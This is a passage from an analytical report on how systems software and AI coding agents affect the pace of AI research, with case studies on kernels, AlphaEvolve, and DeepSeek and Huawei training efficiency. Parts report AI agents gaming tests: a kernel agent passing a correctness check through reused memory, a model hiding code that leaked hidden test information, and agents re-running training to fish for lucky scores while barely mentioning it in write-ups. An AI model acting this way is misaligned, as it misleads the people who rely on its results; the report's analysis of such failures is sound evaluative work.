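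Software that speeds up only final training runs does little for research. If OpenAI had made its final runs 1.5 times as fast, their share of its computing would have dropped from 9.6% to 6.4%, and the freed chips would have allowed 3.5% more of everything else. The same speedup in the other work would have allowed 50% more of it. But engineers concentrate their tuning on final runs, because a week spent on a kernel is worthwhile for a run that lasts three months, and seldom for a design that a researcher may drop after one test. Denain and Wu point out that experiments also use chips less fully because of failed jobs, debugging and pauses between runs.

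### More experiments, shorter waits, less engineering

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how soon they get results. Different software serves each of the possible gains, and some of it works against the others:

| Gain | Software that provides it | What it can cost |
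|---|---|---|
| More experiments per chip | Kernels, compilers, short number formats, schedulers that pack small jobs together | Longer queues, time spent on tuning |
| Shorter wait for each result | Parallelism, fast startup and recovery, schedulers that put urgent jobs first | More chip-hours per experiment |
| Less engineering time per idea | Frameworks, debugging tools, kernel languages, coding agents | Slower code |

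Parallelism can make each experiment faster while reducing the number a company can run. At the critical batch size, doubling the chips finishes a run a quarter sooner but uses 50% more computation. A company that ran all its experiments this way would complete a third fewer of them with the same total computation.

Queues cause a similar conflict. In the simplest model, jobs of random length arrive at random times and the cluster runs them one after another:

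average wait = average run time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

If a cluster runs jobs one at a time in the order they arrive, the average wait is four times the average run time when the cluster is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times when it is busy 95% of the time. Real schedulers shorten the wait by running many jobs at once and letting short ones go first, but a company that wants quick results still has to leave some chips idle.

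Saving engineering time speeds up research only if the chips can run the extra experiments. Suppose ten researchers each need five days to prepare an experiment, so the team prepares two per day, but the cluster can complete only one per day. Halving the preparation time would only make the queue grow faster. Doubling the speed of the software on the chips would double the number of results, but doubling it again would add nothing, because the team would still prepare only two experiments per day.

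The limits are less strict in practice because researchers with spare chips can run larger experiments, and those waiting for chips can think harder about what to run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an argument by Whitfill and Wu that compute and researchers' work are complements in frontier experiments, so adding more of one helps less without more of the other. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. If the same relationship held for smaller changes, doubling their speed would make progress only about 1.35 times as fast.

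More experiments also help only if small ones predict what works in large runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, but nobody knows how far this holds as the largest runs grow. If a useful test always needs 1% of the compute of a full run, the compute for each test grows as fast as the compute for the full run. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year, a yearly software gain of about 1.27 times would offset only a small part of that growth. Chan and colleagues also found no direct evidence on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, slow progress.

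### From AlexNet to PyTorch

The best-known case of software opening up a line of research is AlexNet, an image-recognition network built in 2012 by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Researchers had been training convolutional networks like it, which scan every part of an image for the same small patterns, since the late 1980s. Krizhevsky wrote fast GPU code for the convolutions and trained the network's 60 million parameters on two gaming cards in five to six days. In the ImageNet contest, AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

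If ordinary processors had taken ten times as long, each run would have lasted about two months, and the team, training one version after another, could have tried six a year instead of about 60. But AlexNet also needed the GPUs and a collection of 1.2 million labeled images that had existed for only a few years, so its success does not show how much the code alone contributed.

Two experiments from the same period come closer to a comparison. In 2012, Google trained a network with about a billion connections on 1,000 ordinary machines. A year later, a Stanford-led team trained one of similar size in a couple of days on three machines, using GPUs, a fast network and software written for both. Chips and code changed together here too, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of software, but a university group could now run experiments that had recently required a Google data center.

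The next change saved researchers' time more than computing time. Many researchers used to derive the formulas for a network's gradients by hand and program them separately, so every change to the model required new formulas and risked new errors. Theano, which the University of Montreal developed from the late 2000s, derived the gradients automatically from a description of the model and generated code for either ordinary processors or GPUs. Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, did the same for large groups of machines.

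Some earlier deep learning frameworks originally required the researcher to define the whole calculation before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch, released by Facebook in 2017, ran each operation as soon as the program reached it, so researchers could stop anywhere and inspect the numbers. Running operations this way gave the software less chance to save time by rearranging and merging them. Still, PyTorch's developers reported in 2019 that its speed was within 17% of the fastest framework's on every benchmark they tried. Researchers were evidently willing to give up some speed for code that was easier to change, and a later PyTorch feature, torch.compile, recovered part of that speed.

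Researchers adopted PyTorch quickly. TensorFlow led at most major conferences in 2018. The researcher Horace He counted the 2019 conference papers that used either framework, and PyTorch's share was 69% at the computer-vision conference CVPR and over 75% at two language conferences. His count reflects researchers' preferences, mainly in universities, but doesn't show whether they produced more or better results after switching. There appears to be no study that compares similar groups with and without a new framework, and one would be difficult to do now because AI research was growing rapidly over the same years for other reasons.

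### The hardware lottery

Tools that make some experiments easier to run than others also influence which ideas succeed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can look like failures until suitable hardware exists, as convolutional networks did for about two decades. Hooker expects specialized chips to make the problem worse, because they widen the gap between ideas that fit them and ideas that don't.

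Small examples of the lottery are easy to find. Reflection chose 128 over 256 for one of Beam's internal dimensions because the kernels supported 128 better, and DeepSeek redesigned part of a model to make fusion easier. It is harder to tell whether the lottery has determined anything larger.

Mixture-of-experts models partly support the argument. Researchers proposed the basic idea in 1991, and Google used it in a language model with up to 137 billion parameters in 2017. The software suited these models poorly because TPU compilers required arrays of fixed size, so each expert could process only a fixed number of tokens and any surplus skipped the layer. MegaBlocks, a set of GPU kernels from 2022, let experts process different numbers of tokens without dropping any, and trained such models up to 40% faster than a leading library. Most leading open-weight models now use mixture-of-experts.

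But poor software was only part of the reason for the delay. The design's advantage appears to grow with scale, so even with perfect kernels it might have helped very little in the small networks of the 1990s. Engineers also wrote the missing software because early results suggested it would be worth the effort. So the lottery probably slowed the idea down, but it didn't decide the outcome.

Hinton and two colleagues proposed capsule networks in 2017 as a way to represent how the parts of an object fit together. Capsule networks use many small matrix operations where ordinary networks use a few large ones. In 2019, two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, described how hard it was to run these operations efficiently on accelerators. The standard kernels didn't match them, and working around this meant repeatedly rearranging data in memory. Few researchers tested capsules on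 large problems, and the field moved on. Capsules may have been no better than ordinary networks. Hooker's argument is hard to test mainly because there is no evidence of what an idea would have achieved if nobody could test it at scale.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion is a current example of a method that lacks efficient hardware. Text diffusion drafts a whole passage and refines it over several passes instead of writing one token at a time. But existing chips suit it fairly well, because they can use each reading of the weights for every token in the passage. Serving software is the bigger obstacle, because the key-value cache relies on earlier tokens staying the same, and in text diffusion they can change with every pass.

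Researchers can also influence which hardware gets built next. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms and software for expected hardware before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Large developers can do this more easily than universities. When DeepSeek publishes the ratio of computation to bandwidth that its models need, chipmakers have a commercial reason to take it into account.

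### What researchers say limits them

Surveys and interviews have produced conflicting results, partly because they covered different people and different questions. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, who were more concerned about a shortage of talent than of compute. The survey took place before the rapid growth in training runs that followed ChatGPT, and included many academics working on small models.

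For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies and four who had left one. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One company researcher called human time "a very key constraint" on current progress.

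These answers concern what might slow the automation of AI research, not what slows the participants' own work. The sample was also not random, because the interviewers invited 182 people and chose many of them for their work on self-improving AI. Field and colleagues describe two earlier interview studies, which covered eight and five researchers. None of these samples is large enough to rank compute, engineering and ideas, and the answers may differ between a researcher with thousands of chips and a student with eight.

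The limits have probably shifted since then, because AI agents now do much of the coding. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. It also notes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argues that R&D as a whole speeds up by less than the researchers do, because it needs compute as well as labor. If so, software that gets more experiments from each chip becomes more valuable as engineering takes less human time.

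Researchers' estimates of their own speed are unreliable, however. In an early 2025 trial, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic staff survey and judged it weak evidence, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A survey about a new scheduler or framework would have the same problems.

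### What a direct test would need

No public study appears to have measured research speed before and after an infrastructure change inside a leading AI company, though companies have described single incidents. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer working with Claude traced the fault to one debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. The incident shows that one setting can disrupt a lot of research, but it doesn't establish how much time researchers lose to infrastructure problems in an ordinary month.

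The closest thing to a before-and-after study concerns AI assistance. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a lower estimate of 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

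Even with that access, METR could only estimate the cause. A 10% or 20% research speedup from a new scheduler would be too small to detect in an interval that wide. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning.

A company could learn more by introducing new software to its research teams in random order over several months and comparing teams that have it with teams still waiting. Letting teams volunteer would bias the result. METR (2026) ran into this problem in a newer productivity study, in which developers chose which tasks to include and some were reluctant to do certain work without AI. Each group would also need its own share of the cluster. Otherwise, teams with faster software would free up chips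 and shorten the control group's queues too, making the measured gain too small.

Schedulers already log how long jobs wait and run, and whether they fail. To tell whether better infrastructure speeds up research, a company would also have to record the time from a researcher's first code change to a usable result. It would need the size of each experiment too, since teams may respond to faster software by running bigger tests. Counting experiments isn't enough, because the extra ones may be the least promising.

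Whether the research got better is the hardest part to measure. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published for their models over several years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss any improvement in that area. The loss also falls when a company simply trains larger models. The study would have to compare the groups' best training recipes at equal compute, several months after the change.

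Companies have begun to release some of the background data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly report how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-led research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much compute, experiments and long training runs limit their progress. Such reports would show where researchers wait, but measuring how much of that waiting better software removes would require a controlled comparison.

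## Can AI systems improve the software they run on?

AI agents already write kernels and scheduling rules that large companies use. Google reports that one kernel cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%, and that one scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity. Agents achieve much larger speedups on code that nobody has tuned, but have done poorly at inventing new training methods.

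### Why kernels suit AI agents

An AI agent can judge each new version of a kernel by timing it and comparing its output with that of a trusted program. Both checks finish within minutes, so the agent can test far more versions than an engineer could write. A new training method takes longer to judge because its benefit may appear only late in a training run or only in large models.

Much of the work is also trial and error. Suppose a kernel divides its matrices into tiles along three dimensions, with eight possible sizes for each, and has five possible settings for how far ahead it loads data. An agent could test all 2,560 combinations (8 × 8 × 8 × 5) in about seven hours at ten seconds each. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes Meta's kernel-writing agent, gives the real example of fusing a matrix multiplication and a normalizing step into one kernel. An expert might see that the two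 could be combined, but finding tile sizes that make the fusion worthwhile takes extensive testing.

Many of these agents work in an evolutionary loop. A language model proposes changes to a program, and a test program runs the result, checks it and times it. The loop keeps the highest-scoring versions and gives some of them to the model as starting points for the next round. The versions it keeps can include ones that score well only because the test is faulty.

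### How tests reward wrong or slow kernels

A correctness test usually compares outputs on a few random inputs and allows for small rounding errors. A kernel can pass and still fail on arrays of a different size.

Timing is also easy to get wrong. Because the central processor queues kernels in advance, a timer that doesn't wait for the chip to finish measures only how long it took to send the command. If the test runs the kernel repeatedly on the same input, the data may stay in the chip's cache, which makes the kernel look faster than it would be in a real model.

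The best-known failure is the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. Sakana said the agent's kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Within days, outside programmers reran some of the kernels and found that one with a reported speedup of about 150 times was three times slower than PyTorch.

The test program calculated the correct answer with PyTorch before running the new kernel. The memory that held this answer was then freed and reused for the new kernel's output array. The kernel did only part of the calculation, but the correct numbers were still in that memory, so the comparison passed. Sakana acknowledged that its agent had found a way around the correctness check, and it revised its results.

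Arithmetic can expose many such errors. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 137 billion operations. An H100 needs at least 0.14 milliseconds to do this in 16-bit precision, so if a timer shows 0.01 milliseconds, either the kernel has skipped work or the timer is wrong. A test program can also fill the output array with meaningless numbers and clear the cache before each run, then wait for the chip to finish before stopping the timer.

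Researchers have since repaired some of the public tests. *PACEvolve* (2026), which presents another evolutionary agent, changed a standard benchmark's timing script to fix its cache handling and prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. But newer models look for weaknesses more actively. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

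### What companies have put into use

Results from software in daily use are less vulnerable to these problems, because a kernel that gives wrong answers would eventually damage a product. The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary agent that uses a fast Gemini model to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate better ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication in Gemini into smaller pieces. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the agent had no information about the hardware and used only measured running times.

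The new kernel was 23% faster, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have been a small part of the work. At 1.23 times the old speed, it takes 1/1.23 = 81% of its old time, a saving of 19%. If that saving amounts to 1% of the whole run, then

kernel's share of training time = 0.01/0.19 = about 5%

A 1% saving shortens a 90-day training run by about 22 hours. Halving the training time would take 69 such savings, each cutting 1% of the time left after the previous ones.

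AlphaEvolve also wrote a short rule that helps Borg, Google's cluster manager, choose machines for jobs. By May 2025, the rule had been in production for over a year and had recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, across all services and not only AI. Engineers can read the rule and correct it if it causes problems, which is an advantage in software that controls so many machines.

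The agent sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5% by modifying low-level instructions that engineers usually leave to the compiler. Google DeepMind doesn't report the effect on a full training run. If attention took 20% of the time in each training step, the speedup would cut training time by at most 5%.

A year later, Google had made AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing its next TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also found new rules for deciding which data to remove when a cache fills up. This took two days, while earlier work of this kind had taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, the system cut the data written to storage for each request by 20%.

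The payments company Klarna reports a much larger gain. It used AlphaEvolve on one of its biggest models, doubling the training speed and improving the model's quality. Klarna's software had probably been tuned much less than Gemini's. The better quality also suggests that AlphaEvolve changed more than the kernels, so the doubling may not come from systems software alone.

*KernelEvolve* reports speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads at Meta. In one detailed test, a kernel ran 1.2 to 2.0 times as fast for most array sizes and was never slower. These figures apply to individual kernels, so by Amdahl's law a whole model speeds up less. Meta also says the agent shortened development from weeks to hours, which matters because the company uses several kinds of chip and each needs its own kernels.

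The largest gain in a complete training system came only partly from an agent. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a research institute in Shenzhen, China, trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further on Huawei's Ascend chips. Utilization rose from 11.67% with the public software to 34.22%. An agent called AuraKernel optimized some of the slowest kernels, with a mathematical solver choosing the tile sizes.

The kernels can't explain the whole improvement. In the institute's own measurements, exchanging data took up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels of any kind. If the chips did their communication and arithmetic one after the other, even infinitely fast arithmetic would have made training only about 1.9 times as fast. The rest of the improvement must have come from changes to parallelism, communication and the division of work between the Ascend chips and ordinary processors.

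### Benchmarks and comparisons with people

Researchers at Stanford introduced KernelBench in early 2025. It consists of 250 PyTorch tasks, from single operations to complete networks. For each task, a model must write a kernel that gives the right output and runs faster than PyTorch. At first, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. METR soon showed that much of this weakness came from how researchers had used the models. METR removed unsuitable tasks and gave the models more attempts and feedback from tests, and the best model then achieved an average speedup of 1.8 times.

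In *PACEvolve*, an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,000 attempts at each kernel on an A100 GPU. It beat the best kernel on a public KernelBench leaderboard in every case tested. But for plain matrix multiplication it only came close to PyTorch, which uses kernels that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years. A speedup over expert code is therefore better evidence of an agent's skill than a speedup over PyTorch.

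TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure model AlphaFold, allows a better comparison because human programmers had competed to write the fastest kernel for it. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover beat the best human entry by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task judged the result legitimate and found that it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better. Another agent then cut the running time on an H100 by 4%, from TTT-Discover's 1,161 microseconds to 1,114, according to *Aster* (2026).

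AI companies run similar tests before they release a model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made a kernel 427 times as fast as the starting version. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. The model achieved this result in an experimental setup, and its speedup in Anthropic's standard setup was less than half as large. The same month, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had cut the time a script took to fine-tune a language model from 300 seconds to 47, while a human reference solution took 94.

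Such large speedups are possible only when the starting program is slow. No agent could make a kernel that already runs at 70% of the chip's peak more than about 1.4 times faster, unless it found a way to do less arithmetic. The tests show that models can do several days of an expert's work on an untuned program, but not how much they could improve a company's best code. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's warning levels for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it, as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027.

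### A test on code that people have already tuned

In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. After many improvements to the code, the record reached 85.56 seconds in March 2026. METR (2026) had AI agents start from that record and compared the cost of their improvements with that of human ones. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500.

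METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The best agents had horizons of up to about $3,000, which corresponds to an improvement of 1.2%, or one second. Spending more on them added little. METR attributes this to agents finding only certain kinds of improvement, so that once those are gone, a second agent has little left to find.

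The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR repeated the runs with their final code. They had only been picking out lucky runs. If training times varied by 0.5% from one run to the next, the fastest of 100 identical runs would be about 1.25% faster than the average, which is as large as the best agents' real gains. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, although METR thinks the contest's organizer would accept only about 70% of their changes.

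METR's setup may have made the agents look worse than necessary. The agents had constant access to four servers of H100s and ran many experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the maximum speedup. The test also leaves out people working with agents, which is how most developers use them. If a model's developer had already trained it on the speedrun, the result could mislead in either direction, because the model might have learned some of the easy improvements in training, and others might already be in the code.

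### Inventing a training method

Agents did worse when they had to come up with a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a way of training models after pre-training, and gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

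At best, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline. But it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from changes outside the task. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and left out those changes, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own. A company using such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time they save.

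The models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original.

A second test had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors judged the output. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

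### Is systems work being automated first?

Most of the researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. The evidence since then mostly supports this view. Agents have written kernels that run in production and beaten human experts in a kernel contest, but they fell well short of human research in the two open-ended tests.

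But the tests don't isolate the difference between systems software and training methods. A kernel agent may get a thousand quick attempts, each with a reliable score. In the SDPO test, every attempt needed a training run, and chance had a large effect on the score. Agents might find better training methods too if they could test them as quickly and reliably. The NanoGPT contest offers some support for this, since its runs are short and it rewards both kinds of improvement. Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 models, came out of that contest.

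Some systems work is slow and expensive to test. To find out whether a new recovery method works on 100,000 chips, an agent would need the whole cluster and would have to wait for rare faults or cause them. Agents can still help engineers with such systems, for example by reading logs and tracing errors, but they can't try thousands of versions as they do with kernels. AI is first automating the parts of systems software that fit on a few chips and have a dependable test.

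Agents also seem to be taking over routine support at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that staff find agents especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Attendance has dropped at several teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Requests in a main internal support channel have also fallen. These observations don't show how much faster research has become, but they concern a kind of delay that faster kernels can't remove.

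### What spending on coding agents shows

OpenAI's researchers have rapidly increased their use of coding agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. In October, Emberson fitted a trend to these data for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Growth at that rate can't last long, because after a year of monthly doubling the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million worth of agents a day.

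The dollar figures for the agents' output are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs, and they include failed work on the same basis as successful work. Every experiment in METR's runs with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 cost money, but the runs improved nothing. Even at OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

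The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had grown significantly too. More chips alone would have allowed more experiments. The count also doesn't measure whether the additional experiments were useful. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure as researchers, and its spending figures don't separate their work from the rest, so we can't tell from them how much went into systems software. Google's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a much smaller number, but it measures chip time saved rather than effort.

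## Can better software make up for restricted or weaker chips?

Better software can make up for slow links between chips and for untuned kernels, but it can't supply missing memory or extra chips, or close the gap when one chip is several times slower than another. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips with restricted links. Huawei's and AMD's attempts to catch up with Nvidia show what software can do on other hardware.

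### How DeepSeek trained V3

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explains that the H800's links inside a server carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, but language models don't need 64-bit precision. It has the same peak speed as the H100 in the 16-bit and 8-bit formats that matter for training.

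Slow links between chips are a serious problem for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to cross the network in nearly every layer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that this exchange took about as long as the arithmetic. If the chips had paused their arithmetic during the exchange, training would have taken about twice as long.

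DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, lets chips keep computing during the exchange. Each chip holds one slice of the model from near the beginning and one from near the end, and micro-batches enter the pipeline from both ends. A chip therefore usually has one micro-batch going forward and another going backward, and it can compute for one while the other's tokens travel to their experts. In a 19.9-second training step that Zhao and colleagues measured, the chips spent 14 seconds on these paired passes and stood idle in the pipeline for 2.1 seconds, about a tenth of the time. DualPipe has to store two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that feeding the pipeline from both ends later turned out to be unnecessary.

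The communication code takes advantage of the links inside a server, which were still about three times as fast as the network. V3's router can send a token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the software then forwards it over the internal links to the right chips. If a token's eight experts would otherwise be in eight different servers, this limit halves the network traffic. It also restricts which experts the model can combine, so the hardware influenced the model's design. The forwarding used 20 of each chip's processing units, about 15% of them if the H800 has as many as the H100.

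DeepSeek also did most of the matrix multiplication in 8 bits, which no developer of a large open model had done before. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek's kernels therefore move the partial sum to 32-bit registers after every 128 products. They also scale numbers in small groups to limit the effect of outliers. In trial runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. By the rule of thumb used earlier for 4-bit training, making up for a gap of that size would take about 5% more compute.

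### What V3's chips achieved

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training for a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that gives

speed per chip = 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 s) = 343 TFLOP/s

Zhao and colleagues published higher figures because they include the attention step, which they count in two ways:

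| What the count includes | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 FLOP per parameter | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Attention to earlier tokens | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Attention between all pairs of tokens | 432 | 44% | 22% |

The true limit lay between the two peaks, because attention and a few other operations stayed at higher precision.

The reported GPU-hours probably leave out time lost to failures. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying this by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total. This suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from normal training speed rather than taking it from the cluster's records. DeepSeek does say it never had to roll the run back to an earlier state.

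A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B separates the effect of the model's design from the effect of the software. Llama's chip-hours here are calculated from its 41% utilization and exclude interruptions.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion | 9.8 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| TFLOP/s per chip | 405 | 385 | 1.05 |
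| Chip-hours | 26 million | 2.7 million | 9.8 |

Almost all of the difference between DeepSeek and Meta comes from DeepSeek's model, which needs a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Meta's. DeepSeek's chips were slightly slower than Meta's, even with 8-bit arithmetic.

But without the software, the design would have lost most of the tenfold saving to waiting. Suppose that 8-bit arithmetic takes one unit of time and the exchange between experts takes another. In 16 bits, the arithmetic would take up to two units, so a step with neither technique would take up to three, compared with about one for a step with both. DeepSeek's systems work therefore cut the time per step by up to a factor of three relative to simpler software on the same chips.

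The widely quoted $5.576 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 covers 2.788 million GPU-hours, including later training stages, at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of spending on R&D compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, developing V3 took $25 million to $58 million worth of computing.

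### Training on Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that a model with 718 billion parameters reached 30.0% utilization on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% on about 4,000. Total throughput rose 2.4-fold, from 0.61 to 1.46 million tokens per second. Adding chips contributed a factor of 1.5, and better use of each chip contributed a factor of 1.6.

Huawei's engineers began by choosing a model to suit the hardware. They simulated about 10,000 designs and picked a wide one with relatively few layers, because Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to their memory and network bandwidth. In the simulation, a design with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than the same design with 66. The engineers then reorganized the traffic between experts, moved some activations to the servers' ordinary memory and shifted experts between chips to balance the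 load. According to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), the same work raised utilization by 35% for a smaller model, which fit in memory without the extra transfers and recalculation.

Pangu Ultra MoE's 30% utilization is not far below DeepSeek-V3's 39% to 44%, but each Ascend chip processed only about 240 tokens per second, while each H800 processed about 1,540. The two models have nearly the same shape, so their tokens need a similar amount of arithmetic. Utilization explains at most a factor of 1.5 of this sixfold gap. Most of the rest must come from the Ascend chip's lower peak speed, though the two runs may also have used sequences of different lengths. Reflection's Beam used newer Nvidia chips that, at only 21% utilization, still did more work per second than DeepSeek's H800s.

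The Shenzhen institute's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which nearly tripled utilization to 34%, used a newer chip, the Ascend 910C. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) cites the Shenzhen government as saying the cluster had 1,000 chips. That is enough to refine an existing model but far too few to pre-train a leading one.

*SLAI T-Rex* reports that exchanges between chips that shared a layer or held copies of the model took up 25% of kernel time, and traffic between pipeline stages took up 19%. Expert traffic, DeepSeek's main problem on the H800, took up only 8%, because Huawei connects 384 of these chips with fast links. The engineers rejected a later version of DualPipe because it would have sped up only a minor part of the work and its extra copy of the weights wouldn't have fit in memory. They split the attention layers between two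 chips instead of four, which reduced the largest category of traffic.

The kernels had two problems. First, the backward pass of V4's sparse attention took 17% of the arithmetic time, but the chip's arithmetic units were busy less than 10% of the time because the kernel spent most of its time collecting scattered data. An AI agent made it up to 1.24 times as fast, which saves about 3% of the arithmetic time. Second, each training step ran more than 206,000 kernels. One operation that only converts numbers between formats ran 40,000 times. Engineers fused chains of such operations into single kernels.

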